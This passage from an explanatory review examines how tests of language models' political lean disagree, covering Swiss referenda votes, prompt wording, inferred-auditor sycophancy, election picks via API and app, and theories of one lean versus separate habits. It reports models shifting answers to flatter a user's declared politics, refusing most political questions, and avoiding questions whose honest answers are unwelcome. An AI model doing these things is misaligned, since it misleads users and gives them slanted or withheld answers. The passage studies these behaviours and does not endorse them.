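Anthropic treats the top four even-handedness scores in the table as similar, so their order may be partly due to chance. The scores also depend on the grader. When GPT-5 graded a sample of the prompts, its scores for the models correlated with Claude's at 0.86 for even-handedness, 0.82 for refusals and 0.76 for opposing perspectives. According to Anthropic's appendix, the two graders disagreed most about even-handedness when grading Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one response only said that the issue was complex and didn't do the task, while Claude failed it. Llama's last place on even-handedness could therefore be less clear under another grader.

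The models were also tested under different conditions. Both Claude models ran with Anthropic's system prompt, which contains instructions to treat political topics even-handedly. Grok and Llama had their own system prompts, and GPT-5 and Gemini had none. This makes the ranking of companies hard to interpret but does not affect the comparison between columns, since each model had the same setup for all three scores.

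### A Swiss questionnaire and 48 referenda

The largest reported shift is between two tests that both measure stated opinion. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, by the independent researcher Joel Barmettler, uses two tests from Swiss politics. One is Smartvote, a voting advice questionnaire with 75 policy questions, such as whether Switzerland should introduce a national minimum wage of 4,000 francs a month. Barmettler gave it to 72 models, kept 66, and compared their answers with those of 184 members of the National Council, a chamber of the Swiss parliament. He scored only 67 questions because the other eight asked respondents to divide up a budget.

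Switzerland also holds national referenda several times a year, and its parties publish official recommendations on how to vote. Barmettler gave nine leading models the government's short summaries of 48 referenda held between March 2021 and March 2026 and asked each model to vote yes or no. He checked how often each model's votes matched the recommendations of six parties: the Social Democrats and the Greens on the left, the Green Liberals and the Centre in the middle, and the FDP and the Swiss People's Party on the right.

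As earlier research would suggest, the 66 models clustered to the left of the parliamentary average on Smartvote, and they generally agreed most with the Social Democrats and Greens and least with the Swiss People's Party. Chinese and Western models did not differ detectably, and neither did open and closed ones.

Eight of the nine leading models could be compared on both tests. For each, Barmettler calculated the correlation between a party's position from left to right and the model's agreement with it. The average was −0.77 on Smartvote, meaning that agreement was generally lower with parties further to the right. On the referenda, the average was +0.34, and none of the eight correlations differed significantly from zero. Agreement on the referenda peaked in the middle, and for five of the eight models it was highest with the Centre. Average agreement with the Social Democrats was 4 percentage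 points higher than with the Centre on Smartvote, but 22 points lower on the referenda.

All eight correlations moved in the same direction. If each had been equally likely to move either way, the probability of this would be 2 in 256, or about 0.8%. This change is therefore unlikely to be due to chance in which models took part, even though there were so few.

The size of the change is harder to interpret, because the tests score agreement differently. Smartvote answers range from 0 (no) through 25 and 75 to 100 (yes), and the score is:

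Agreement = 100 × (1 − average squared difference / 100²)

On a Smartvote question, a model that answers "rather yes" (75) gets an agreement score of about 94 with a politician who answers "yes" (100) and about 44 with one who answers "no" (0). On a referendum, the scores would be 100 and 0, so differences between parties look smaller on Smartvote. Barmettler acknowledges that he cannot completely separate this effect from a real change in behaviour, but he argues that it cannot by itself move a peak from the left to the centre.

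Two models rejected most of the 48 proposals. With German summaries, Grok 4.20 voted yes on 3 and Mistral Large on 8. Grok rejected 91% of the proposals where a yes was the progressive choice and 94% of those where it was the conservative choice. For Mistral, the figures were 78% and 88%. Neither difference was statistically significant, so the rejections don't show opposition to the left. Barmettler calls this general tendency to vote no an aversion to change. It can change a model's party match without changing its left-right position, because the left-wing parties recommended change more often than the others did. The other six models voted yes on between 45% and 65% of the proposals, so a tendency to vote no explains their shift less well.

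Another possibility is that the models remembered the results. GPT-5.4 voted with the eventual majority in 97.9% of the referenda, and news reports that the models could have learned from probably covered most of the votes. Barmettler argues that remembering an outcome does not determine which party a model matches. But if the Centre's recommendation usually won, a model that reproduced the outcomes would look centrist. His better evidence against memory is that models did not do significantly worse on votes held after their release. But these samples are small. Llama 4 matched the majority in 75% of the earlier votes and 62.5% of the eight later ones.

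The two tests also cover different policies. A model that always gives the same answer about a given policy could still match different parties on the two tests if the referenda included more issues on which it agrees with the centre. Asking about the same policies in both forms would remove this problem.

Refusals limited which models could be compared. Barmettler removed four models from the Smartvote results because they refused more than a quarter of the questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the most, at 83.6%. Gemini was also the ninth model in the referendum test, where it refused 98% of the votes when given only the short German summary. It refused 13% when given the full official text and 54% in Romansh, the smallest of the four national languages. Mistral refused 42% of the short Romansh summaries, while Grok refused mostly when given longer texts, especially in French. The shift towards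 the centre therefore describes only the models that voted, and nobody knows whether Gemini's votes would have shown the same shift.

Both tests were forced choices, although Barmettler presents the referenda as a test of behaviour on concrete decisions. The models had to pick one of four answers on Smartvote and answer yes or no on the referenda, without elaborating. No model wrote a campaign speech or summarised the arguments. The results show that a model's stated opinions can have a different profile on a questionnaire than on a ballot, but they don't show whether either profile would appear in its writing.

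### How to read a low correlation

The Swiss study also bears on whether the two tests put the models in the same order. Across the eight models, position on the Smartvote questionnaire had a correlation of −0.25 with how much more a model's votes matched the Social Democrats than the Swiss People's Party. Barmettler concludes that the questionnaire does not predict the votes. A low correlation can mean that two tests measure different properties, but it can also have other causes, which need to be ruled out first.

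One is that the tests are unreliable. Reliability is the share of the variation in a test's scores that comes from lasting differences between models and not from noise. Noise in either test weakens the correlation that researchers observe:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of test A × reliability of test B)

If two tests have reliabilities of 0.6 and 0.7, the square root of their product is about 0.65, so the tests would correlate at only about 0.65 even if they measured exactly the same property. An observed correlation of 0.45 would then correspond to a true correlation of about 0.7.

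The answer depends on what counts as noise. Sakhawat and colleagues got very stable results when they reran their questionnaires with identical prompts, but a test can pass that check and still give results that depend on its wording or language. In the referendum experiment, GPT-5.4 gave the same answer in all four languages on 98% of the votes, but Mistral did so on only half. For a researcher studying Mistral's politics in general, most of that variation is noise, and a German-only test would not reveal it.

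Models that are too similar cause a different problem. Height is a useful predictor of success in basketball across the whole population, but a much weaker one among professionals, who are nearly all tall. Language models are bunched together in the same way. On the main axis of the Smartvote results, the 66 models varied less than the politicians within four of the six parties. If two tests have a correlation of r in a varied group, and a narrower group has only a fraction u of the original spread on one of them, the expected correlation in the narrower group is:

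r × u / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

With a correlation of 0.7 and half the spread, this gives 0.44. The tests have not changed, but they now have less to distinguish.

Leaving out a single unusual model can change how closely two questionnaires appear to agree. In the scores published by Sakhawat and colleagues, the correlation between models' average scores on the economic scales of the Compass and SapplyValues is 0.53. It falls to 0.37 without Grok 4, the model furthest to the right on both.

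The number of models also matters. With eight models, a correlation of −0.25 has an approximate 95% interval from −0.8 to 0.55, so the true relationship could be strongly negative, moderately positive or absent. A correlation across eight models has to exceed about 0.7 in size to reach the usual threshold for statistical significance. A study needs about 29 models to have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.5, and more if several come from one company, because models that share training data and methods are not independent cases.

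The news-labelling result is more informative. Across 26 models, the correlation between economic scores on the Compass and labelling error was 0.02, with an approximate 95% interval from −0.37 to 0.41. A strong relationship is therefore unlikely among models like these, but a modest one is possible.

The Swiss study provides good evidence that the best match moved from the left towards the centre, because all eight models shifted the same way and the finding does not depend on ranking them. It is still unknown whether the models furthest left on the questionnaire also vote furthest left, because a correlation of −0.25 across eight similar models is compatible with almost any answer.

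## How much of the disagreement comes from the way the model is asked?

The same model can score differently on two tests because the test conditions differ. One test may limit answers to thirty words while another allows a full page, or one may use a bare API request while another uses a real account with months of stored conversation. Several experiments vary one of these conditions while keeping the model the same, which shows how much that condition can change the score.

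### Thirty words and an untitled essay

The prompt in the *Washington Post* test limited answers to 30 words. It also told the models to write at a ninth-grade level, avoid the first person, leave out details of the prompt and give "the essay" no title. The replication removed these instructions in two steps, and then removed some of the questions.

| Version of the test | GPT-5.5, left only | Claude Opus 4.8, left only |
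|---|---|---|
| The *Post*'s own result | 80.0% | 43.3% |
| Replication with the same instructions | similar | 38.0% |
| No word limit | 62.0% | 16.7% |
| No instructions | 34.0% | 9.3% |
| No instructions, evenly contested questions only | 15.8% | 0% |

GPT-5.5's share of left-only answers fell by 64 points from top to bottom, and the instructions account for 46 of them. The other 18 come from the final step, which removes some questions without changing the format. The percentages are consistent with a design of 30 questions asked five times each, with 19 of them kept in the final step. If that was the design, GPT-5.5 gave 36 left-only answers out of 55 on the eleven discarded questions, such as the one about conquering territory, and 15 out of 95 on the rest. All 14 of Claude's remaining left-only answers were on discarded questions.

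The split between 46 and 18 points also depends on the order of the steps. Discarding the questions first, while the word limit still applied, might have accounted for more or less of the fall.

Further runs tested the instructions one sentence at a time. The word limit had the largest effect, as one would expect, but the ban on a title seemed to matter more than the reading level. A title has no obvious connection with politics, so the effect more likely came from the word "essay" in that instruction, which may suggest writing that argues for one side. Results from paraphrases without that word were consistent with this explanation, although the differences were within the margin of error. If this explanation is right, the *Post* was partly testing persuasive writing without intending to.

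Two language models also rescored the 95 answers to contested questions under a stricter rule that counted an answer as leaning left if it expressed a preference for the left or gave right-leaning arguments no serious attention. By that rule, 72.6% of GPT-5.5's answers leaned left, compared with 29.5% of Claude's. A separate rating of each answer's overall position placed 67.4% of GPT-5.5's answers left of centre, but only 10.5% solidly left.

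GPT-5.5 scores 15.8% or 72.6% on the same 95 answers, depending on what the judge counts. This 57-point gap is larger than the combined effect of the *Post*'s instructions. The instructions greatly exaggerated how often GPT-5.5 leaves out the other side, but they did not create its preference for the left. Claude had a lower left-only share than GPT-5.5 in every version.

### The person who seems to be asking

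A questionnaire prompt usually contains no information about who is asking. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, tested whether models infer it. Sycophancy here means adapting an answer to what the user seems to want. They first gave six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the Political Compass, a Pew quiz and 1,540 questions from Pew's surveys of Americans. They then repeated the two quizzes and the 500 survey questions on which Democrats and Republicans differ most, adding a sentence that introduced the asker as either a conservative Republican ("As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question") or a progressive Democrat.

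For the survey questions, the researchers used the Wasserstein distance to measure how far each answer was from those of real voters. When a model picks a single option, this is the average number of steps between that option and the voters' choices, divided by the largest possible number of steps. Suppose a question has four options, from strong support to strong opposition, and the model chooses the first. If 60% of Democrats choose the first option, 30% the second and 10% the third, their choices are on average 0.5 steps away (0.3 × 1 + 0.1 × 2). Dividing by the maximum of 3 steps gives a distance of 0.17. If Republicans split 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% across the four options, their choices are on average 2 steps away, a distance of 0.67, so the model's answer is closer to the Democrats' answers.

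Without an added sentence about the asker, the six models were closer to Democrats on 70% to 77% of the 500 questions. That range fell to 14% to 43% for the conservative asker and rose to 85% to 93% for the progressive asker. On the Political Compass, five of the six models moved into the right-hand half for the conservative asker, while GPT-4o stayed on the left.

Measured by distance, the shift to the right was about eight times as large as the shift to the left. Törnberg and Schimmel take this as a sign that the default prompt already implies that the asker wants a left-leaning answer, so a sentence identifying the asker as progressive would add little. The usual audit score would then partly measure the model's inference about the auditor.

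Some of that asymmetry is arithmetic, as the paper acknowledges. A model that is closer to Democrats on 75% of questions can gain at most 25 points but lose up to 75. The progressive sentence covered roughly half the distance to 100%, while the conservative one removed about 40% to 80% of the Democratic share. Measured this way, their effects look much less unequal. The distance measure has a similar limit, because a single answer can never perfectly match a group of voters who disagree with each other.

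A second experiment found the opposite asymmetry in most models. *Framing the Narrative* (Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) placed short biographies of the user before questions from American, British and Australian election surveys. A biography might describe the user as a Black man in his forties who finished secondary school and is liberal. Of the eight models that gave enough usable answers, six shifted further from their answers to a politically neutral user when the user was liberal than when the user was conservative. GPT-6 Luna shifted by 0.51 points for a liberal user and 0.17 for a conservative one on a five-point scale. In every model, the user's stated ideology affected answers far more than race, gender, age or education did.

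Both experiments support the finding that models shift their answers towards a user's declared political identity. The identity that causes the larger shift differs between the experiments, so the asymmetry is weak evidence about who models assume is asking when the user declares no identity.

### Testing the imagined auditor

On the 30 most partisan questions, Törnberg and Schimmel also asked the models directly which option the asker wanted to hear, before the models chose their own. With the bare prompt, the models named the option favoured by Democrats 75% of the time, compared with 87% for the progressive asker and 19% for the conservative one. When asked to describe the unknown asker, they mentioned a researcher, pollster or similar figure in 94% of descriptions, usually because of the multiple-choice format.

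These replies fit the theory, but they also fit a simpler one. A model that treats the Democratic answer as correct may predict that any sensible asker wants to hear it, in which case the lean would explain the 75%, rather than the other way around. The models also placed the unknown asker at 3.9 on a scale from 1 (very liberal) to 7 (very conservative), almost exactly in the middle, which is hard to reconcile with a strong assumption that the asker is progressive.

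A better test is to replace the imagined academic with somebody else, because models that lean left to please an academic should lean left less for other people. Törnberg and Schimmel tried a student doing civics homework, an "ordinary American" answering a survey, and a retiree who had received the survey in the mail. Compared with the bare prompt, the average distance from Democratic voters changed by −0.01 for the student, +0.04 for the ordinary American and +0.03 for the retiree, against +0.47 for the conservative Republican on the same questions. GPT-5 accounts for most of the small shift to the right. Its distance from Democrats rose from 0.17 to 0.32 for the ordinary American, while the other models barely moved on average.

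Introducing the asker as a university researcher who audits AI changed the answers little. This could be because the models already answer as if such a person were asking, or because introducing the asker as an auditor has no effect on their answers.

Törnberg and Schimmel also argue that a model with firm left-wing convictions should have resisted moving right for the conservative, yet the models that started furthest left moved the most (a correlation of 0.80). But a model that starts further left has more room to move right under almost any explanation, and with only six models the correlation narrowly misses statistical significance (p is about 0.06).

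The conservative sentence might also have worked as an instruction to answer as a conservative would. A less ambiguous version, which described the asker as a researcher at the conservative Heritage Foundation, produced a smaller shift in the same direction. This suggests that role-play doesn't fully explain the shift, though it may well contribute.

There is therefore strong evidence that declaring an identity changes a model's answers, but only weak evidence that models lean left by default because they answer as if a progressive auditor were asking. Models gave much the same left-leaning answers to a user who said she was retired as to one who gave no identity. They may have a lean of their own, or they may answer as if almost everyone except a declared conservative prefers the Democratic answer. A user would notice no difference between the two until she mentioned her politics.

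### Choosing an option or writing a reply

Macmillan-Scott and colleagues also compared answer formats directly. Their ten models responded to the same political material by rating a statement on a five-point scale and by answering an open question in up to 50 words. Three LLM judges placed the written answers on the same scale. For the seven open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, the scores from the two formats had a correlation of 0.58 and fell on the same side of the scale in 70.6% of cases.

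Judging errors explain only some of the mismatch. On a sample of 200 replies, the judges' scores correlated at 0.85 with human annotators' scores. If the human scores are correct and the errors are random, perfect judging would raise the correlation between formats from 0.58 to about 0.68 (0.58 / 0.85).

The task also changed with the format. One multiple-choice item asked the model whether it agreed that immigration "depresses wages and takes jobs from American workers". The open version asked how immigration does this. A model could reject the statement in the first format and still set out the argument for it in the second, and the judges might then score its text as opposed to immigration. This probably helps explain why one-sided premises had larger effects in open text for eight of the ten models.

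Loaded words had the reverse pattern, with a larger effect in multiple choice for nine of the ten models. The researchers tested this with pairs of questions that differed only in their vocabulary, such as "the Ukrainian government" and "the Kiev regime". In the open-weight models, changing the vocabulary reversed the side the model took in 24.0% of multiple-choice pairs but only 9.8% of open-text pairs. The figures for three closed models were 7.3% and 1.2%, although GPT-6 Luna alone reached 20.9% in multiple choice. Perhaps this is because a model can qualify a loaded term in a written reply but not on a five-point scale. The 9.8% figure is rough, because it ranged from 7.8% to 20.5% depending on which judge did the scoring.

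Before collecting data, Macmillan-Scott and colleagues predicted stronger effects in open text. The result was mixed, because the format makes some influences stronger and others weaker. Nobody can therefore convert a multiple-choice score into an expected score for written replies by adding or subtracting a fixed amount.

### Permission not to choose

Answer options can also determine whether a model's stated preferences seem to match its behaviour. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) examined this in 24 models, using 16 general values such as truthfulness and privacy. Political tests use the same kinds of forced choices, though the study was not about politics.

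The researchers measured stated preferences by asking the model to compare two values in the abstract. They measured revealed preferences by having it choose between two actions in 3,000 detailed dilemmas, where each action favoured some values over others. Each procedure ranked the values from 1 to 16, and the researchers calculated the correlation between the two rankings under different rules.

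When the models had to choose in both procedures, the correlation varied widely from model to model. The researchers then let the models answer "equal preference" or "depends" when comparing values in the abstract, but still made them choose in the dilemmas. The correlation rose markedly, from about 0.2 to about 0.7 for Llama 3.1 405B. When the models could also decline to choose in the dilemmas, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many of them.

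The rise occurs because letting the model decline removes arbitrary picks from the stated ranking. If a model has no real preference between privacy and creativity, a forced choice still records one, and it counts as much as a firm preference. The fall occurs because many models declined so often in the dilemmas that few choices were left to build a ranking from, so a correlation near zero may reflect missing data more than inconsistent behaviour.

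None of the three rules gives the true correlation. Under the rule that produced the highest correlations, the models declined at least 48% of the abstract comparisons, so a correlation of 0.7 describes only the preferences they would commit to. But the results are a reason to be cautious about any single figure for the gap between what models say and what they do. For instance, the Swiss comparison of a questionnaire with referendum votes forced a choice in both tests, and it is unknown how the correlation would change if models could answer "it depends" on the questionnaire.

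### The API, web search and the consumer app

Convovo's election study forced the models to choose, and it used an interface that most people never use. According to IBTimes UK, GPT-6.1 Sol nearly always chose Democrats, Grok 4.7 mostly chose Republicans, and the two named the same candidate in fewer than 10% of the races. Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026), which relays a TechCrunch report, says that GPT picked the Democrat in 57 of 67 heavily Republican districts and Grok picked the Republican in 47 of 72 heavily Democratic ones.

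Both models could search the web, but they used different sources and focused on different issues. Grok's answers drew on the social network X 41% of the time and on a Christian conservative voter guide 39% of the time. It searched more often for candidates' positions on immigration, taxes and crime. GPT relied heavily on Wikipedia, Reddit and news organisations, and searched more often for positions on healthcare and abortion. It also searched for Democratic candidates more than for Republicans, and sometimes overlooked the Republican.

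Tapan Parikh, the Cornell University professor who leads Convovo, then repeated 30 races without web search and gave the models the candidates' names. GPT chose 24 Democrats and one Republican, and declined five times. Grok declined 27 times and chose Democrats in the other three races. Parikh concludes that GPT's preference is in its weights, the numbers a model learns in training, while Grok's choices depend on its search terms and sources.

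The evidence for GPT is fairly good. Democrats were 96% of the candidates it named without search and 97% with search. Even if all five missing answers had been Republican, Democrats would still have made up 80% of its choices.

Grok's result is much harder to interpret because 27 answers are missing. If it had answered every time, its Republican share could have been anywhere from 0% to 90%. The run shows that Grok rarely names a candidate without search, but not that its Republican lean disappears. What a model chooses to search for may also be part of its politics. If Grok looks up crime where GPT looks up healthcare, that difference comes from the model or its instructions, before any website has an influence.

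Some of those instructions are hidden. According to UA.News' *Grok chose Republicans in 92% of responses, while GPT chose Democrats*, every API request to Grok included about 1,240 extra tokens (the short pieces of text that a model processes) that the researchers could neither see nor remove. Nobody outside the company can tell whether these tokens affected Grok's choices, so even an API test may not show how a model answers without added instructions.

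OpenAI replied that a forced recommendation through the API does not reflect ChatGPT. This is a strong objection to any claim that ChatGPT steers 97% of its users towards Democrats, but a weaker one to the claim that the underlying model favours Democrats, because a model can decline to state a preference it has. Parikh said that when the consumer apps did recommend candidates, their choices largely matched his API results, but IBTimes UK gives no figures for this.

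Testers can check whether a model's answers differ between the API and the app. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) describes an audit of voting information by the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. Anthropic objected that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the audit used the API. The nonprofit replied that it had compared Claude's API and web answers internally and found them similar. That comparison covered errors on matters such as registration deadlines, so it doesn't show whether political slant is also similar in both.

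### ChatGPT in people's own accounts

The audit by Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP) tested the ChatGPT app itself. A browser extension sent the election questions from each participant's own account, twice with the memory of earlier conversations switched on and twice with it off. Comparing the two answers from each setting showed how much ChatGPT's replies vary by chance. Two LLM judges then rated each answer on a scale from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side).

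Memory had a small effect. The difference in slant between an answer with memory and one without was larger than the difference between two answers in the same setting, by 0.12 standard deviations before the election and 0.16 after it. Memory moved answers towards the user's party by about 0.10 standard deviations before the election and 0.08 after it, though the later figure could be due to chance (p = 0.07).

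One sentence in Törnberg and Schimmel's experiment had a much larger effect, but their asker stated a party affiliation in the prompt and demanded the model's view. The Princeton participants asked for information, and ChatGPT could only draw on their past conversations. Before the election, it reported earlier discussion of politics, elections or government for only 41% of them. Törnberg and Schimmel's experiment probably shows how much a model's answers can change, while the Princeton result is a better guide to how much ChatGPT's answers change for ordinary users.

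The audit also found a slant in ChatGPT, the product that OpenAI had offered as the fairer test. On news questions that the researchers asked in both waves, its answers averaged −0.93 before the election and −0.92 after it, nearly a third of the way from neutral to the Democratic end of the scale. ChatGPT showed this slant even though it almost never recommended a candidate. The news itself may be partly responsible, since an accurate account of a bad week for Republicans would tend to favour Democrats.

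ChatGPT named candidates more often after the election. Personalisation had little to do with this, since ChatGPT named a better match 17 times with memory on and 17 times with it off. Before the vote, 78% of its answers to requests for voting advice cited Democracy Works, a nonprofit that supplies official voting information, but none did afterwards. The average length of these answers fell from 506 words to 377. The researchers cannot tell whether ChatGPT responded to the end of the election or to the past tense of the questions, and they have not shown that the absence of Democracy Works as a source caused the change.

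### What the conditions leave unexplained

Differences in prompting cannot explain why scores differ on the same text. Anthropic's three scores ranked models differently even though they came from one set of responses, and the two scoring rules in the *Post* replication gave results 57 points apart on one set of answers. In these cases, the results differ because of which property the tester chose to count.

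Differences in how the model is asked can account for very large disagreements between tests. The *Post*'s instructions raised GPT-5.5's left-only share from 34% to 80%, and all six models that Törnberg and Schimmel tested moved from the Democratic side to the Republican side when the asker claimed to be conservative. When two published tests differ by this much, readers don't need to assume that the model has two kinds of politics until testers have matched the length, the asker, the answer options and the product.

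No experiment has varied all these conditions together on the same models, so their share of the overall disagreement is unknown. Adding up the separate effects would be unreliable because they may overlap. For instance, a conservative asker might change the answer less when the model has a full page to present both sides.

The way a model is asked changes the size of its lean more than the direction. GPT-5.5 still preferred the left without the *Post*'s instructions, the six models stayed close to Democrats when a retiree was asking, and GPT-6.1 Sol still chose Democrats without web search. Format also seems unlikely to explain all of the Swiss shift from the left to the centre, since both of those tests required a choice.

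## Do the measures reflect one political disposition or several?

Suppose a chat model gives left-leaning answers to a questionnaire, writes equally good essays for both parties, and refuses more requests from the right than from the left. Using the same length, asker and product in every test would probably remove some of these differences, but not all. Four explanations are possible for the rest. The model may have a single political lean that every test measures with some error. Its developer may have trained several habits separately. It may have no lasting lean and adapt to whoever seems to be asking. Or it may have a tendency unrelated to politics, such as caution about change, that looks political on some tests. A questionnaire score would help predict how the model will summarise the news if it has one general lean, but not if its habits are unrelated.

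### One lean, measured with noise

The single-lean account is that training gives a model a general preference for one side, which affects everything political it does, and that tests disagree because they are unreliable and because some tasks reveal little of this preference. If this is right, the measures should agree on direction, models that are further left on one measure should usually be further left on the others, and more reliable tests should agree more closely. Rozado found that four methods all put chat models on the left, which supports the prediction about direction but not the one about how models rank.

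Economists distinguish between what people say they want (stated preferences) and what their choices imply (revealed preferences). The two often differ, partly because people describe their ideals or give answers that sound good. Psychologists have found similar gaps. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which broad personality traits rarely correlated above 0.20 with specific behaviours, while the intention to do a particular thing correlated with doing it at about 0.47. So even in a person, a modest correlation between two political tests would not rule out a single disposition.

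In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (2026), Slama, Souly and colleagues looked for such links in five models, using 72 entities to which a person might donate. They did not name the models or the entities. Each model first compared all 2,556 pairs of entities by their positive impact on the world. In separate conversations, a simulated user who had won $1,000 in a lottery asked the model which of two entities to give it to. The rankings from each model's stated preferences and from its advice correlated at 0.94 to 0.98.

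The researchers had started the models' replies for them, or told the models how to begin, to prevent refusals. Without this step, the models refused more often when the choice involved entities they had ranked low, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.83. The same preferences therefore seemed to affect opinions, advice and refusals, as we would expect if each model had a single political lean. But a model might rank controversial entities low and also avoid discussing them, in which case controversy would explain both the low rankings and the refusals.

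Preferences had much less effect on how well the models worked. When a user promised to donate the prize from a reading quiz, two models answered slightly more accurately if the money would go to an entity they preferred, one did the opposite, and two showed no clear difference. Even in the clearest case, accuracy rose only from 88.9% for the least preferred entities to 89.5% for the most preferred. Harder tasks that involved web searches or breaking into test systems showed no detectable effect, although those experiments could have missed a small one. If political preferences work the same way, they would affect which candidate a model recommends more than how well it writes a speech for either. That is only a guess, because a speech, unlike a quiz question, has no correct answer.

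Consistent preferences within one test are also weak evidence of a lean that affects everything a model does. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), researchers fitted a single ranking of policies to each of seven models, and the rankings predicted an average of 92% of the choices left out of the fitting. The paper still reports a gap between the models' preferences and their behaviour. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar problem in economic games, where preferences estimated from direct questions did not reliably predict what models did in the last round. The predictions were most consistently wrong about how much money the model itself received.

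### Several habits, trained separately

According to the separate-habits account, instruction tuning teaches a model to abstain when asked for its opinion, to write what a user requests, and to decline what looks risky. Different rules and annotators may shape each habit, so the habits need not favour the same side. Tests should then agree well if they measure the same habit and poorly if they don't. Anthropic's three scores fit this prediction, since they ranked the same models differently.

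The best-known example of a model passing one kind of test and failing another comes from research on social stereotypes. Psychologists distinguish explicit bias, which people express when asked for their views, from implicit bias, which appears in associations and choices they make without much deliberation. Many Americans, for instance, support equal opportunity at work but treat applicants differently when they hire. *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) adapted this distinction to eight models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus.

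GPT-4 did very well on existing tests of explicit bias. When a question did not give enough information to choose between two people, it correctly said so 98% of the time. Bai and colleagues then gave language models lists of words and asked them to write one of two labels after each, such as "black" or "white". In one answer, GPT-4 put "white" after all eight positive words and "black" after all eight negative ones. The models showed bias on 19 of 21 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health.

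Bai and colleagues also tested decisions, by asking models to compare two people instead of judging each separately. GPT-4 strongly disagrees that women are bad at managing people, but when it had to assign a couple, Julia and Ben, to lead one workshop on weddings and one on management, it tended to give Ben the management workshop. Biases in decisions were weaker than biases in word associations. The models also refused about 20% of the decision tests but none of the word association tests, so training them to refuse sensitive requests would have protected users from only some of the biased answers.

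A political equivalent might ask a model to choose which of two speakers, a union organiser and a gun-shop owner, should open a debate on community and which should open one on extremism. If the model always assigned the gun-shop owner to the debate on extremism but declined to answer every question on a questionnaire, the questionnaire would not reveal this pattern. But the stereotype results do not show that models have political associations of this kind, and the models that Bai and colleagues tested are now at least two generations old.

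In the experiment by Slama and colleagues, refusals depended on how highly the model rated an entity, which is hard to explain if refusing is a separate habit. When three of the models declined to choose between entities they rated highly, they nearly always said that donating was a personal decision. For the entities they rated lowest, they gave that reason only 51% to 61% of the time, and in more than a quarter of refusals they said that they had to remain neutral. The habits may therefore be partly separate, with some preferences affecting several of them.

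### No fixed lean, only adaptation

The adaptation account holds that a model continues a political conversation as it would any other text, by inferring from the context which answer is expected, so it has no fixed position across conversations. If so, scores on the same test should change when the asker or the setting changes, and different tests should agree when those conditions match. Törnberg and Schimmel's finding that six models moved towards the Republicans when the asker was conservative fits this account well.

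Gu, Wang and Han (2025) argue more broadly in *Alignment Revisited* that a model infers from each situation which principle to apply. They wrote 23 general questions, paraphrased each ten times, and compared models' answers with their choices in concrete cases. One question was whether it is acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five. In a corresponding case, the model controlled a car that would hit five pedestrians unless it swerved into someone else. The probability that GPT-4.1 followed a given principle differed by an average of 37 percentage points between the general question and the cases, compared with about 36 points for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

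These differences may exaggerate the inconsistency. In one version of the car case, swerving kills two people instead of one, and a person who would sacrifice one life to save five might reasonably hesitate to sacrifice two. Another general question asks whether people care more about looks than money in a partner, not which the model itself prefers. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) add in *AI Revealed Preferences* that both halves of the experiment are hypothetical. The model says what a car should do but doesn't drive one, so the experiment compares two kinds of stated preference.

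Kocielnik and colleagues tested whether models' stated intentions and attitudes still match their behaviour in a separate conversation. They questioned 11 models, then used tasks in the same or a separate conversation to measure risk-taking, honesty about their own confidence, bias in word associations, and sycophancy. For sycophancy, the correlation between the models' answers and their behaviour fell from 0.47 in a shared conversation to −0.07 in separate ones, apparently because the earlier answers were no longer there to influence the behaviour. When the researchers combined all the tasks, only two of the 11 models kept a clearly positive correlation across separate conversations.

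However, some behaviour was very stable. A model's bias in word associations in one setup correlated with its bias in the other at 0.98, and the correlation between attitudes and honesty fell only from 0.67 to 0.53. Models may therefore adapt in some respects and not in others. When a model expressed a stronger intention to avoid stereotypes, it also tended to produce more of them. The correlation between stated intentions and unbiased behaviour was −0.59 in shared conversations and −0.66 in separate ones.

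These experiments did not involve party politics, but two political results also count against pure adaptation. GPT-6.1 Sol still chose mostly Democrats when it had no web search, and the models in the auditor experiment gave nearly the same left-leaning answers to a retiree as to an unidentified asker. The second result is weaker evidence, because the models may predict that almost everyone wants those answers.

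### A tendency that only looks political

Fourth, the model may have a general tendency that happens to match a party's position on some questions. If the left proposes most of the reforms on a ballot, a model cautious about change will reject more of the left's proposals. A model that defers to experts will tend to agree with the left about climate change and with the right about rent control, which most economists oppose. Such a tendency should also show up outside politics, for example when a user asks whether an office should replace software that works. The model's apparent politics should change when the other party proposes the reforms or when experts agree with the other party.

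The two Swiss models that rejected most referendum proposals, whichever side favoured them, are the clearest political example of caution. Wang and colleagues provide evidence of another general tendency. They gave 20 models pairs of questions, and the models had to answer the one they chose from each pair. The models strongly avoided questions to which an honest answer would be unwelcome. The effect was 310 points on the Elo scale used for chess ratings, which means a model would choose such a question over an otherwise similar one only about 14% of the time. All 20 models also tended to avoid requests for ethical judgments.

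Such a model could help one party's supporters less without favouring the other party. If people on either the right or the left more often asked questions whose honest answers they would dislike, the model would avoid more of their questions. Wang and colleagues did not test this, and their models chose between questions instead of refusing them, so using their results to explain refusal asymmetry is speculative.

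Caution about change cannot explain much of the leftward lean on questionnaires. Faulborn and colleagues used reversed statements to test models. A model that dislikes change would reject both a rise and a cut in the minimum wage, so its score would stay near zero, but the instruction-tuned models still leaned left. Deference to experts is harder to rule out because experts may agree with one party on many issues in a questionnaire. If a tendency to be kind or fair leads a model to left-wing answers on nearly every issue, it is hard to say how that tendency differs from a left-wing disposition.

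### Campbell and Fiske's test

In 1959, the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed a way to check whether several tests measure one trait. Researchers measure at least two traits, each by at least two methods, and compare all the correlations in a table called a multitrait-multimethod matrix. The second trait is necessary because two tests can agree without measuring the intended trait, for example because both give higher scores to respondents who habitually disagree with statements.

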